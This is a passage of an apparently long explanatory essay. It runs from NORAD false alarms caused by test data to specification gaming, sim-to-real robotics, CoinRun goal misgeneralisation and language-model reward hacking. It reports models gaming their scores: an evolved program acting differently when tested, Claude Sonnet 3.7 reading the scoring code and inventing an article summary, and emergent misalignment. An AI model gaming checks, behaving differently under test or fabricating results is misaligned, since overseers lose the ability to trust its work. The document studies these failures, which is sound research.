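Brown told Carter that such an incident could not recur, because NORAD had banned connecting the test computer to the main system without first coordinating it and warning everyone concerned. Less than four months later, test data passed as real twice in two days. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) describes both cases. On 5 March 1980, a computer at a west coast radar site that was not yet in service matched a simulated target to a real one and sent the result to NORAD. On 6 March, during a test of the satellite system, an operator at a ground station in Australia set a switch to the wrong position, and the station transmitted test data as real.

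Neither leak came through the connection that NORAD had banned, so the ban may have worked for that connection, but there were other routes. In a letter of 14 March, eight days after the second leak, Hartinger assured the Air Force that "stringent safeguards" were in place to prevent a repetition.

Both leaks were harmless because people knew about the tests. For the 6 March test, the organisers had notified all participants 72 hours ahead, switched on warning lights in the command centre and kept a telephone line open between the sites. A general was monitoring the test. The test data were still indistinguishable from real data, so the officers relied on other information to recognise them.

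The separate test centre, with its own computers away from Cheyenne Mountain, began work that September. GAO concluded that this type of alarm should not recur, since NORAD no longer tested on the live system. In testimony four years later, summarised as *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, GAO reported that NORAD had addressed the known causes of false events but that the events had not stopped.

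### A 46-cent chip

Unlike the 1979 alarm, the false alarms of June 1980 did not involve a simulation. NORAD checked its lines to the other command posts by continuously sending them a message in the same format as an attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, a faulty 46-cent chip began replacing some of the zeros with 2s.

SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles, and eighteen seconds later it showed more. The duty controller sent the bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. When SAC called NORAD, the staff had no sign of missiles and could not see what their own equipment was transmitting. The alarm recurred on 6 June, while NORAD was running its computers in the same configuration to find the fault, and SAC's crews started their engines again.

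Officers at every command post decided within minutes that the data were false. As in November, the sensors showed no attack, but this time the warnings were also implausible. Captain Victor Budura of NORAD noted in a talking paper, *3/6 June False Indications*, that different centres had displayed different numbers at different times, with sudden jumps to counts such as 200 or 2,000. Hart and Goldwater add that the numbers followed no logical pattern for an attack. Checking whether an attack makes sense would catch a broken chip far more easily than a good simulation, because a random fault is unlikely to produce the coherent attack that a test scenario is written to show. Comparing the warnings with direct sensor readings exposed both false alarms.

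An airborne command post in the Pacific took off on 3 June even after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat, because it was following the procedure for the conference that was still in session.

The best-known story about the November 1979 alarm may actually describe the false alarm of June 1980. In Gates's memoirs, William Odom, a military assistant, woke Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. A minute before Brzezinski planned to telephone the president, Odom called again to say that the other warning systems showed no attack. Gates attributes the alarm to exercise tapes, which fits November, and the National Security Archive followed his account in 2012. Kimball dates the call to 3 June 1980. The hour fits the June alarm, as does the figure of 2,200, which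 a chip that turned zeros into 2s could easily have produced.

NORAD afterwards changed the line-check message so that it no longer resembled a warning, which made a fault in it less likely to be mistaken for an attack. It also installed a display of what it was sending to the other command posts. SAC told its duty officer to compare NORAD's warnings with independent data taken directly from the sensors, under most conditions, before alerting the bomber force. Previously, officers had acted before checking this data.

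### The Moon and the limits of correctness

Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist, opens *The Limits of Correctness* (1985) with an earlier false alarm. In October 1960, a new early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland indicated a large Soviet missile attack. The Moon had risen and was reflecting the radar's signals, which the designers had not foreseen. According to Cantwell Smith, the officers dismissed the warning because the system was new, international tension was not particularly high and Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, was in New York. These were sensible reasons to think an attack unlikely beforehand, but none of them was a second measurement of the sky.

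Cantwell Smith uses the case to explain what a proof that a program is correct can and cannot establish. Nobody can write a program that deals with the world in all its detail, so designers start with a model that includes certain objects and properties and leaves out the rest. In a missile-warning system these might be missiles, speeds and trajectories. The designers then use the model to describe what the program should do. A proof of correctness shows that the program fits this description. Because the proof compares one description with another, Cantwell Smith thinks "correct" is too strong a word and "consistent" would be better.

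The program's outputs, however, affect the world, not the model. If the model leaves out something that matters, the program can match its description perfectly and still raise an alarm about the Moon. There is a mathematical theory of how programs relate to models, but none that could guarantee that a model fits the world. More careful proofs do not help, because they only address how the program relates to the model.

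The alarm of November 1979 fits this argument fairly well. The warning software assumed that any correctly formatted message meant a sensor had detected something. This was normally true, but not once the test scenario entered the live system. A program could have processed every message as designed and still displayed an attack that was not happening.

This example has two difficulties. First, NORAD never established the cause. If a machine malfunctioned or the software departed from its design, the case is partly one of plain incorrectness, like the broken chip in June 1980. Second, test data differ from the Moon because NORAD's engineers knew all about them. They could have marked every message to show whether it came from a test, and designed the displays to make the mark obvious. On this view, the alarm is an argument for a more complete specification and is weak evidence about the limits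 of specifications in general.

The second objection is right about the remedy, and such a mark would probably have been easy to add. But somebody has to set the mark, and the program has to assume that they set it correctly. At the ground station in Australia on 6 March 1980, the switch that determined whether data went out as test or as real was in the wrong position. The computers that received the data could not have detected this from the data alone. The people on the open telephone line knew the data came from a test because they had known about the test for three days.

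## Agents trained in simulators, from evolved creatures to robot hands

An agent training in a simulator cannot check its observations against an outside source, the way the NORAD officers could by telephoning a radar site. Its observations, the effects of its actions and its score all come from a single program. If that program has an error in its physics, a move that depends on the error is scored like any other, and nothing in training indicates that the move would fail elsewhere.

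An agent trained in a simulator may score in ways its designers never intended and learn skills that stop working on a physical machine. Engineers have become fairly good at preserving the skills by training the agent in so many versions of the simulator that the physical world resembles one more version. This training does nothing to prevent unintended scoring, and it can do harm if an action has worse consequences in reality than in the simulator.

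### Points instead of a race

*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known example of specification gaming, an agent that OpenAI trained with reinforcement learning to play the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. OpenAI wanted the agent to finish the race quickly and ahead of the other boats. It rewarded the agent for the game's score, which a player earns by hitting targets along the route, because it assumed that a high score would mean a good race. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each pass to hit them just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but scored about 20% more on average than human players.

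The boat would have kept circling even with better information about the race, because circling earned points faster than finishing did. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) trace the fault to reward shaping, which means giving an agent points on the way to a goal so that it learns more easily. Badly chosen points change which behaviour scores best. A safer scheme would give the boat points for getting closer to the finish and take away the same number for moving back, so that a full circle earns nothing.

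Whether the boat failed depends on why someone is training it. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a researcher using games to compare learning algorithms wants to know which one scores the most points. The boat did well by that standard, but its looping is a problem when someone wants it to race.

### Creatures that exploited the physics

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects older stories of this kind from researchers who evolve programs and simulated bodies. In digital evolution, a computer copies candidate designs with random changes and breeds from those that score best on a formula called the fitness function.

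Karl Sims published the classic case in 1994. He built simulated creatures out of connected blocks and hoped they would evolve clever limbs or snake-like movements. He measured each creature's fitness by its average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. Evolution produced tall, rigid bodies that gained speed by falling over, and some somersaulted to get further. Sims stopped this by letting each creature settle before measuring its speed.

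Some creatures moved in ways the laws of physics don't allow, because they depended on errors in the simulator. When Sims evolved swimming creatures, his program calculated their motion in small time steps. Errors accumulated when a body part moved fast, so creatures that rapidly twitched small parts swam at impossible speeds. In later work on soft robots by Nick Cheney and colleagues, the simulator saved computing time by taking longer steps for bodies with fewer cells. The robots that evolved had only a few cells, and the lowest ones sank into the ground between steps. The simulator pushed these cells back out, which gave the robots free energy to vibrate along the ground.

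In 1997, Robert Feldt tried to evolve control software that would bring an aircraft to a quick but smooth stop on an aircraft carrier. His fitness function rewarded low stress on the aircraft, the cable and the pilot. Programs with nearly perfect scores evolved almost immediately. They produced a force too large for the computer to store, so the number rolled over to zero and the simulator scored it as no stress. On a real carrier, the same commands would have called for a dangerously large force.

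Krakovna and colleagues argue that simulator bugs are relevant to the real world, even though it has no such bugs, because the false assumption behind a bug matters more than the bug itself, and designers also make false assumptions about real systems. For instance, the designer of a traffic-optimising system might assume, without thinking about it, that the routing software has no security holes. Designers also usually assume that an agent cannot affect its own task specification, they add. This is true in an isolated simulator but not in the world, where the specification is stored on a computer or in somebody's head. The assumption can fail in software experiments too. Lehman and colleagues describe an evolved program that deleted the files containing the correct answers. The test then had nothing to compare outputs with, and gave perfect scores to that program and all its competitors.

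### Organisms that stopped replicating in the test

In Charles Ofria's experiment, unlike the others, the behaviour depended on whether a test was under way. Ofria wanted to study how digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves, evolve to withstand frequent mutations. For this he needed to keep their replication rate from improving. His system paused at every mutation, measured the mutant's replication rate in an isolated test environment, and eliminated the mutant if it replicated faster than its parent.

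Replication rates stayed constant for a while and then started to rise. Ofria discovered that the test environment always presented the same inputs, and that some organisms had evolved to halt when they received them. These organisms passed the test because they appeared not to replicate at all, but they replicated quickly outside it.

The organisms did not need to understand what a test is to do this. Ofria's rule removed those that replicated quickly in the test, and among the survivors, those that replicated quickly outside it left the most copies. The inputs contained enough information to tell the two environments apart, and selection favoured organisms that used it. The boat's score, by contrast, did not reward the agent for using what it could observe about the race.

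Ofria first gave the test the same random inputs as the normal environment. This removed one way of passing, but faster replication was still an advantage outside the test, and organisms evolved that performed the rate-boosting tasks only some of the time, at random. An organism that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test. Ofria finally succeeded by tracking replication rates along each line of descent in the normal environment and eliminating any organism there that would have replicated faster than its ancestors.

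### Language models in 2026

Language models learn from far more than one simulator, but they can also pursue a score at the expense of the task. Çağatan and Zhao gave language models a circuit race in which the agent earns points by stepping onto arrow tiles, although the designers want it to complete laps. In one example, GPT-5-mini spent the last part of a 50-step run moving back and forth between two cells to collect points from the same tile. It mentioned the oscillation in its reasoning but continued anyway.

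GPT-5-mini may simply have been stuck in its loop, so the loop is weaker evidence of specification gaming than its resemblance to the boat in the lagoon suggests. The boat outscored human players by circling, but GPT-5-mini would have earned more by racing. It averaged 9.43 visible points, whereas Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which completed laps, averaged 24.07. Nobody had told GPT-5-mini the aim of the game either.

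Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) provide better evidence in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*. They note that earlier demonstrations with reasoning models included toy games of chess and tic-tac-toe, and they built eight settings that resemble office work, programming and examinations. In one, the model has to answer a set of tasks, but the file describing one task is empty. The model is scored by a loose check that every task has an answer in the right format, though it is presumably meant to report the empty file. In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the file empty, read the scoring code and invented a summary of an article that did not exist.

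All the leading models they tested engaged in specification gaming in most of the settings. Grok 4 did so most often and two Claude models least often. To find out whether training was responsible, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning on problems such as mathematics and coding. The rate of specification gaming rose in every pair, by 32% to 170%. Some of the rise probably reflects greater skill, because the earlier models sometimes could not get far enough in the harder tasks to exploit anything. Telling a model not to exploit a particular weakness reduced the rate substantially but not to zero.

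### Why simulated skills fail on a physical robot

Cheney's vibrating robots got all their speed from a simulator error that let them sink into the ground and then threw them out again, so they would not move on real ground. Roboticists call the differences between a simulator and the world the *reality gap*, and most of them are less dramatic. *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks* (Tobin, Fong and colleagues, 2017) lists bending parts, play between gears, wear and fluid flow among the effects that simulators of the time left out.

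In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues, 2018), OpenAI trained a five-fingered robot hand in simulation to turn a block to a requested position. Tendons move the physical hand's joints, but the simulator applied force to the joints directly. It also treated every surface as rigid and left out the hand's screw holes, where the edges of real objects sometimes caught. Training on the physical hand would have avoided these errors, but the learning method needed millions of attempts, and the hand kept breaking.

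An agent can fail in the real world even if it never exploited an outright bug in the simulator. Suppose that a robot learns in simulation to hold a 78-gram block between two fingers, squeezing no harder than necessary. Friction has to support the block's weight, about 0.76 newtons. If the simulated coefficient of friction is exactly 1, each finger must press with at least 0.38 newtons, so a policy that presses with 0.40 is sufficient. If the real coefficient is 0.7, each finger needs 0.55 newtons, and the policy drops the block every time. Tests in the simulator would not reveal this problem, because the policy never drops the block there.

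The same problem occurs with camera images. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) trained a network on artificial images to estimate a cube's orientation. When trained on images without random variation, the network was off by 3.95° in simulation and by 128.83° on real images, about as bad as random guessing. When trained on varied images, it had a larger error in simulation, 6.52°, but an error of only 7.81° on real images, so choosing by simulated error would have meant picking the version that failed on real images.

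### Reality as one more variation

The varied images are an example of *domain randomisation*, which varies the simulator at random so that a policy cannot rely on any one version. The alternative, making the simulator match the world exactly, is slow and never quite succeeds. In the example of the two fingers, if the coefficient of friction varies evenly between 0.7 and 1.3, the policy that presses with 0.40 newtons drops the block in about 43% of the simulations, loses points, and learns to press harder. At 0.55 newtons it holds the block throughout the range, so it also holds it in a world where the coefficient is 0.7. It would still fail if the coefficient were 0.6, so the range has to include the real value or come close to it.

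Tobin and colleagues applied the idea to vision. They wanted a network that could find an object on a table from a single camera image. For each training image, the simulator changed:

- the positions of the objects, and the number and shape of irrelevant ones
- the colours and patterns of the objects, table, floor, background and robot
- the camera's position, angle and field of view
- the number, position and character of the lights, and the noise in the image

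The scenes looked unrealistic, with surfaces in random colours, gradients and chequered patterns. The researchers hypothesised that, with enough variety, the real world might appear to the network "as just another variation".

Trained only on these images, the network located objects in real ones to within about 1.5 cm on average, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm in simulation. A robot using its estimates picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts. The variety of the training images mattered a great deal. Performance fell markedly with fewer than 1,000 random patterns, and networks trained without irrelevant objects had an average error of 7.2 cm when real ones were present, compared with 1.8 cm.

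Turning a block also depends on physics, so Andrychowicz and colleagues varied the physics in the simulator. The block's size could vary by 5%, the friction by 30% and the masses by 50% in either direction. They also varied gravity and the strength of the motors, delayed some actions, added noise to the observations and gave the block small random pushes. The agent earned points for reducing the angle between the block and its target, with 5 more for reaching it and a penalty of 20 for dropping the block. Unlike the boat, which scored points by circling the lagoon, the agent earned nothing for spinning the block in circles.

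The policy achieved a median of 50 consecutive rotations in simulation, the most a trial allowed, and 13 on the physical hand, where the ten trials ranged from 1 to 50. The median on the physical hand was 0 without any randomisation and 2 when the researchers left out only the variation in physics. With randomisation, learning the task took about 100 years of simulated experience instead of three.

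Memory also helped. Policies without it managed a median of 3 or 3.5 rotations on the physical hand. A policy with memory can use its first few movements to learn about the particular block and hand. After the network had handled a simulated block for five seconds, the contents of its memory could be used to predict correctly, in 80% of cases, whether the block was larger or smaller than average.

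### The Rubik's cube

The engineers had chosen those ranges by hand, which took months of adjustment. For the Rubik's cube, Akkaya and colleagues automated the choice. Training starts in a single simulated environment based on measurements of the real hand. The program repeatedly picks one property, such as the size of the cube, sets it to the edge of its current range and measures how well the policy does. The range widens if the average result is good enough and narrows if it is too poor. The policy therefore faces harder variations only once it can cope with easier ones. By the end, simulated gravity ranged from 6 to 14 metres per second squared, compared with about 9.8 on Earth.

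In ten trials with a fixed sequence of moves, the best policy completed at least half the sequence six times and all of it twice. The policy that learned from hand-chosen ranges never got halfway. Ordinary software worked out the moves and the hand only had to carry them out, so the results show dexterity rather than puzzle-solving. The cube also contained sensors that reported the angles of its faces. When the system used cameras to estimate those angles instead, it got halfway in two trials and never finished.

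When the team reran the robot hand's 2018 block policy, its median fell from 13 rotations to 2, presumably because the hardware had changed since. The newer policy handled changes that were not in its training, including a rubber glove on the hand, fingers strapped together and prods from a plush giraffe, although the researchers did not measure how well.

### Transfer since 2025

Moving from simulation to reality is now routine in some parts of robotics but much harder in others. The survey *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) concludes that many projects have overcome the gap in walking, navigation and handling objects, but challenges persist. According to *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026), training in simulation has revolutionised legged robots, which can cross rough ground and do flips without real-world practice. The paper describes turning objects in a robot's fingers as "not fully addressed".

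*DexSim2Real* (2026) shows roughly how large the remaining gap is. With ordinary domain randomisation, its robot succeeded at an in-hand task 65.3% of the time in simulation and 32.1% in reality. A new method, which uses a large pretrained model to guide the randomisation, raised those rates to 81.4% and 71.2%. For picking up an object and placing it elsewhere, the new method succeeded 92.3% of the time in reality, only 4.5 points below its rate in simulation.

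More variation in training does not always improve results. *AffordSim* (2026) tested robots that had to put a banana on a plate, and varied how far objects could be from their usual position during training. The best model succeeded in 10% of real trials with no variation in position, 50% with a range of 20 cm and 40% with 30 cm. The drop from 50% to 40% means little, since each setting had ten trials and the results differ by one success. But the 30 cm range also came with more than twice as many training examples, which makes the lack of further gain more striking.

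*Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) found that varying the camera's position and the table's height in simulation helped transfer to the real world more than varying the background or lighting, and that varying everything together worked best. In *Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Robot Learning*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) criticise the usual practice of giving the robot one random version of the simulation per attempt. They train on a set of versions at once, so that the robot learns actions that suit several possible outcomes, and report reliable transfer on an object-catching task.

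### When the consequences differ

Domain randomisation teaches a policy to ignore differences that don't affect its score in training. This is harmless for the robot hand, because dropping the block loses points in the simulator and the people running the physical hand don't want it to drop the block either. If the policy treats a real block as one more simulated block, it does what they want.

In strike-or-hold, the same training makes matters worse. Suppose the designers train the program on 10,000 versions of the game, with different maps, screens and missile speeds, and a strike earns +1 in all of them. Striking is the best move in every version, so the program learns to strike whatever the screen looks like. A program trained on only one version might have done something else in a real control room because the screen looked unfamiliar. Randomisation removes this accidental protection.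 The program's skill carries over to the real world, but the program has not learned to avoid the loss of 100 points there, because none of the 10,000 versions included it.

The program might still be able to tell that its situation had changed. Akkaya and colleagues found that their policies' memory contained more information about a cube's size than about its mass, and suggested that size mattered more for the task. Training with a score seems to favour keeping information that helps to raise the score, and knowing whether the world is real would not raise this program's score.

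Designers can address this by also varying the consequences, so that a strike deducts 100 points in some versions. If a reliable signal marks those versions, randomising everything else helps the program's caution carry over to unfamiliar screens.

The simulated penalty for a mistake also has to be large enough. In 2016, OpenAI considered training an agent on many similar games so that it could infer a sensible objective for a new one. It warned that an agent could learn from racing games that leaving the road carries a small penalty, and wrongly conclude that the penalty is also small in higher-stakes settings.

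## CoinRun: an agent that learned the wrong goal from its training levels

An agent can learn the wrong goal even from a well-chosen score, unlike the boat that circled the lagoon, whose score was badly chosen. The usual example is the video game CoinRun. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game to measure how well agents perform on levels they have not seen before. The player starts at the far left of a level and must get past fixed and moving obstacles to reach a single coin at the far right. Hitting an obstacle kills the player. The level ends when the player collects the coin, dies or uses up 1,000 time steps, and only the coin earns a reward. A program generates the levels, so an agent can train on as many as its designers like.

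Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on 100,000 levels and gave it 10 points for each coin. They then tested it on levels where the coin was in a random reachable spot. The agent still got past enemies and obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level.

### Two goals with the same reward

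Langosco and colleagues wanted the agent to get the coin and rewarded it only for that, so the objective was correct. But in every training level the coin lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall, so "reach the coin" and "go to the end" earned the same 10 points. The agent learned whichever rule was easier for its network and training method to pick up, which seems to have been heading right.

This is a case of underspecification, but training several copies from different random seeds would not have exposed it, because the agents that Langosco and colleagues trained this way all behaved the same. Something in the training method apparently led every copy to learn the same wrong rule.

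"Move right" describes what the agent learned more accurately than "go to the end." The training method has two parts, an actor that chooses the moves and a critic that estimates how much reward will follow. The critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference to them. Langosco and colleagues then made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and the actor moved it through every time, although the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the agent as navigating to the coin's original location, which is what it looks like, but an agent heading for that location should have stopped there.

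The share of coins an agent collects is a poor measure of this failure, because an agent that ignores the coin will often run into it by accident. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the same way got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The paper suggests that the difference of 3.63 percentage points may only reflect skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

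Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed at random in some levels. Doing this in just 2% of the training levels, about 2,000 in 100,000, greatly reduced the failure, and larger shares reduced it further. The original levels varied a great deal in layout and difficulty, but this variety did not separate the two goals. A moved coin separates them because an agent that runs past it can finish the level without a reward.

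### Wrong goal, lost skill or wrong score

*Goal misgeneralisation* means keeping one's skills in a new situation while pursuing a goal that matched the intended one only in training. Two other failures can look similar from a distance:

| | Acts skilfully in the new situation | Scores well on the objective as written |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of skill | No | No |
| Specification gaming | Yes | Yes |
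| Goal misgeneralisation | Yes | No |

The CoinRun agent still had the skill to cross the level without falling into a pit, but it missed the points. The boat in the lagoon collected more points than human players did, so its designers needed a better scoring rule, but a better rule would not have changed what the CoinRun agent learned. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that the two failures can also occur together, if designers write a flawed objective and the system then generalises badly from it.

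Langosco and colleagues think an agent that pursues the wrong goal could be more dangerous than one that loses its skills, because an incompetent agent can only cause accidents, while a competent one can use its abilities to reach very bad outcomes. The usual remedies may also make the problem worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes a hypothetical agent that plans with one internal model of how the world works and another of what is worth achieving. If the second model is wrong, improving the first makes the agent better at planning towards the wrong goal.

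An agent can keep pursuing the wrong goal even when it receives evidence that it is failing. *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022) describes such a case from the same researchers' paper *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022). An agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order. During training it shared its world with an expert that visited them in that order, so following the expert earned the full reward. The researchers then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent followed it anyway, even though it could observe the negative rewards it kept receiving. Following had always been rewarded in training, so the agent had never needed to learn when to stop.

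### Whether "goal" says too much

The CoinRun network takes in pixels and puts out moves. A critic could fairly object that "it moves right" fully describes the behaviour, and that calling this a goal adds a purpose nobody has observed. An observer can also fit some goal to almost any behaviour after the fact.

The objection has more force for language models. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) notes that people can infer an animal's beliefs from its actions because they are fairly sure what it wants, such as food. They are often unsure of both a language model's beliefs and its goals, so many combinations of the two could explain its behaviour. In a forum discussion, *more examples of goal misgeneralization*, one of the researchers behind Shah's paper describes a failed attempt to find an example in a language model. The team suspected that a model accustomed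 to summarising news might have learned to value stating facts, and would invent some when summarising essays that contained none. It sometimes did, but the overall impression was that "it does weird stuff", not that it was competently pursuing a goal.

Langosco and colleagues' definition only requires that the agent *appears* to optimise a different reward, so nothing inside the agent has to resemble a human purpose. To apply the definition, they compare two explanations of the agent's path. One is a goal-directed agent, averaged over many possible goals. The other is a "device", a fixed rule that turns each observation into a move, averaged over many possible rules. The case counts as goal misgeneralisation if the agent explanation gives the path a higher probability and the score is low.

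The researchers tested the definition on artificial paths through a grid. The probability of the agent explanation was 0.9999 for a path that led efficiently to the goal's former location, and 0.0674 for one that wandered at random until it hit a familiar route. The definition worked as intended, but the researchers had constructed these paths to be clear examples. They acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, so the evidence that the CoinRun agent has a goal comes from experiments like the one with the wall.

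That experiment is still good evidence, because the description "move right" predicted something new. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the philosopher Daniel Dennett's account of this practice, which he calls the intentional stance. An observer treats a system as if it had beliefs and desires because doing so predicts its behaviour, without assuming anything about its real nature.

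Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested such predictions more widely. They trained 108 agents to find objects of a given colour and shape in mazes, some on one target and others on two in succession. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects it had not had to choose between, covering 276 pairs. If an agent has stable preferences, one number per object should predict its choices. The logistic function σ turns the difference between two objects' numbers, a and b, into the probability σ(a − b) that the agent chooses A over B. If A's number is 1 above B's and B's is 1 above C's, the agent should choose A over B about 73% of the time and A over C about 88%.

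Numbers fitted to some of the pairs correctly predicted, for 89.73% of the other pairs, which object the agent would choose more often. Training had not required such consistency. So "goal" is a reasonable word for agents like these, at least as a summary of what they will do next. The word is less justified for language models. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that behaviour can identify a goal in principle only under strong assumptions, including that the agent pursues the goal optimally and that its learning carries over perfectly to new environments.

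Designers can know that an agent will be consistent without knowing which goal it has learned. In one of Langosco's tests, an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time, following colour rather than shape. Brown and Young's agents also navigated mazes from images, but they generally followed shape more than colour.

### How much variety is enough

In CoinRun, 2% of levels was enough, but that figure does not carry over to other games. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated mouse to find cheese that usually lay in the top-left corner of a maze. The important quantity, which they call α, is the share of levels in which the best way of pursuing the wrong goal does not also serve the right one.

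Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and α is 1%. A mouse that always goes to the corner does perfectly in 99% of the levels and loses at most 1 point in each of the rest, so its average score is within 0.01 of the best possible. Training rarely finds the exact optimum, and if it stops within 0.01 of the best score, it may produce this mouse. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove the general version, but their result shows only that the failure is possible, not which nearly optimal policy training will find.

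In their experiments with ordinary domain randomisation, the mouse pursued the wrong goal until about 10% of the levels distinguished the right goal from the wrong one. In a second game, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, about 1% was enough. The third game rewarded the mouse for using keys to open chests. Keys were scarce in most training levels, so collecting every key was a good strategy, but the test levels had more keys than chests. The threshold was again about 10%.

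Abdel Sadek and colleagues also chose training levels by *regret*, the gap between what a policy scores on a level and what the best policy would score there. A mouse that ignores the cheese has high regret wherever the cheese has moved, so training concentrates on those levels. In the corner game, every version of this method worked when 1% of the levels were separating levels. The strongest version worked in all three games at every share above zero, down to 1 in 100,000, but it needed the best possible score for each level, which designers usually do not know. In the game with keys, one version that had to estimate that score did worse than ordinary randomisation.

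These methods need a way to produce levels that separate the goals, and they need a correct reward in those levels. If α is zero and the method cannot create such levels by editing others, it has none to select. An agent that gets the right levels late may also keep traces of its earlier training. Brown and Young found that agents often kept preferences from their first target after training on a second.

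### The same failure in language models

The closest language-model counterpart to the coin at the end of the level is probably a multiple-choice test in which the answer is always A. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) reports training a model on such questions. The reward was correct, because A was the right answer every time, but the model learned to choose answers by their position. Its behaviour also changed on kinds of questions it had never trained on.

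*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) describes a more extreme case. The researchers trained a small Google model, Gemma 3 1B, to imitate two invented characters. Alice answers a question correctly if it is labelled "Distribution: A" and refuses if it is labelled "Distribution: B", while Bob does the reverse. After this training, the model answered as each character about half the time. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers, with only questions labelled A. This made the model behave like Alice. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on questions labelled A and fell from 40% to zero on the same questions labelled B.

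The questions were identical, so the model could still answer them, and training had only changed which character it used. In another version the labels were years. After training on tasks labelled 2025, the model did badly on tasks labelled 2026 and 2027. Further training on 2026 tasks improved its results for 2026 but not for 2027. Because Barzdukas and colleagues planted these characters deliberately, the experiment shows that a model can succeed under one label and fail under another, but not how often ordinary training produces such a split.

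*Emergent misalignment* may be a related effect. According to a summary by Nature Asia, Betley and colleagues found that training a language model to behave badly in one narrow task can make it behave badly in unrelated ones. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) lists this alongside goal misgeneralisation as a case of unintended generalisation. But the narrow training taught bad behaviour directly, whereas the CoinRun agent learned from a correct reward. Emergent misalignment also seems easier to undo than the early preferences of Brown and Young's agents. OpenAI reports that a small amount of further training, even on data unrelated to the bad examples, can reverse it.

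For language models, the equivalent of moving the coin would be to train on situations where two plausible goals lead to different actions. The forum post *Broadening the training set for alignment* proposes generating many scenarios around key decisions, such as one in which a user argues persuasively that the model should copy itself out of its developer's control. A model that has learned to please the user and one that has learned to stay within its developer's limits may behave alike in ordinary conversations, but they should respond differently to that user.

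### "Win" and "win if nothing real is harmed"

A strike-or-hold program trained only in the game resembles the CoinRun agent, because the rules "win" and "win if nothing real is harmed" earn it the same score in every round. The CoinRun result suggests that the program will learn whichever rule is easier, probably "win", because it has one fewer condition. It may then operate real equipment just as skilfully and do real harm.

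This is an inference from CoinRun that none of the experiments above tested. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives it some formal support by showing that many training strategies risk goal misgeneralisation when two goals are indistinguishable in training, but this does not predict that any particular system will misgeneralise. The inference is weaker for language models, which are trained on a great deal of text about real harm before they play any game, so their training as a whole does contain material that distinguishes the two goals. It might also fail for a simpler agent if real equipment looks so unfamiliar that the agent loses its skill.

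An experiment could test the inference without risking anything real. Researchers would build a game on one sealed computer network and use a second sealed network to stand in for the outside world. Agents would gain 1 point for winning and lose 100 for damaging the second network, and they could win every level without damaging it. One group would train only on levels where the two networks were disconnected, so the penalty never applied. Other groups would also train on some levels where the networks were connected and a visible sign showed it. All the agents would then play new levels with the networks connected.

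The open levels might not need to be common. In strike-or-hold, if a share α of the training rounds counts as real, a program that always strikes averages 1 − 101α points per round, while one that strikes only in the game averages 1 − α. The difference is 100α, so even at α = 0.1% the program that always strikes averages a tenth of a point less per round. The large penalty makes up for the rarity of real rounds, provided that training runs long enough to include some of them.

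If the first group kept winning but damaged the second network, while the others won without damaging it, the inference would hold for these agents. If the first group played badly, its agents would have lost their skill. If the first group avoided damage without ever having been penalized for it, the inference would be wrong for these agents.

Agents that won carelessly might still have missed the sign that the connection was open. Researchers could check whether the agents' internal activity contained that information, as OpenAI did when it read a block's size from the memory of its robot-hand policy. If an agent's network registered the sign and the agent did the damage anyway, it could tell the difference but had not learned to act on it.

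## Language models playing nuclear crisis games

Language models train on text that describes what nuclear weapons do to people, so a model that launches them in a war game has the information that a real launch would kill. The CoinRun agent, by contrast, had encountered nothing outside its levels. Despite what their training text describes, several models have launched nuclear weapons in war games. Some researchers take this as a warning about military use, while others think it shows only that a model told to play a game will play it. How to interpret the launches depends largely on how the experimenters defined success and what they told the models about their situation.

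### Eight nations and fourteen days

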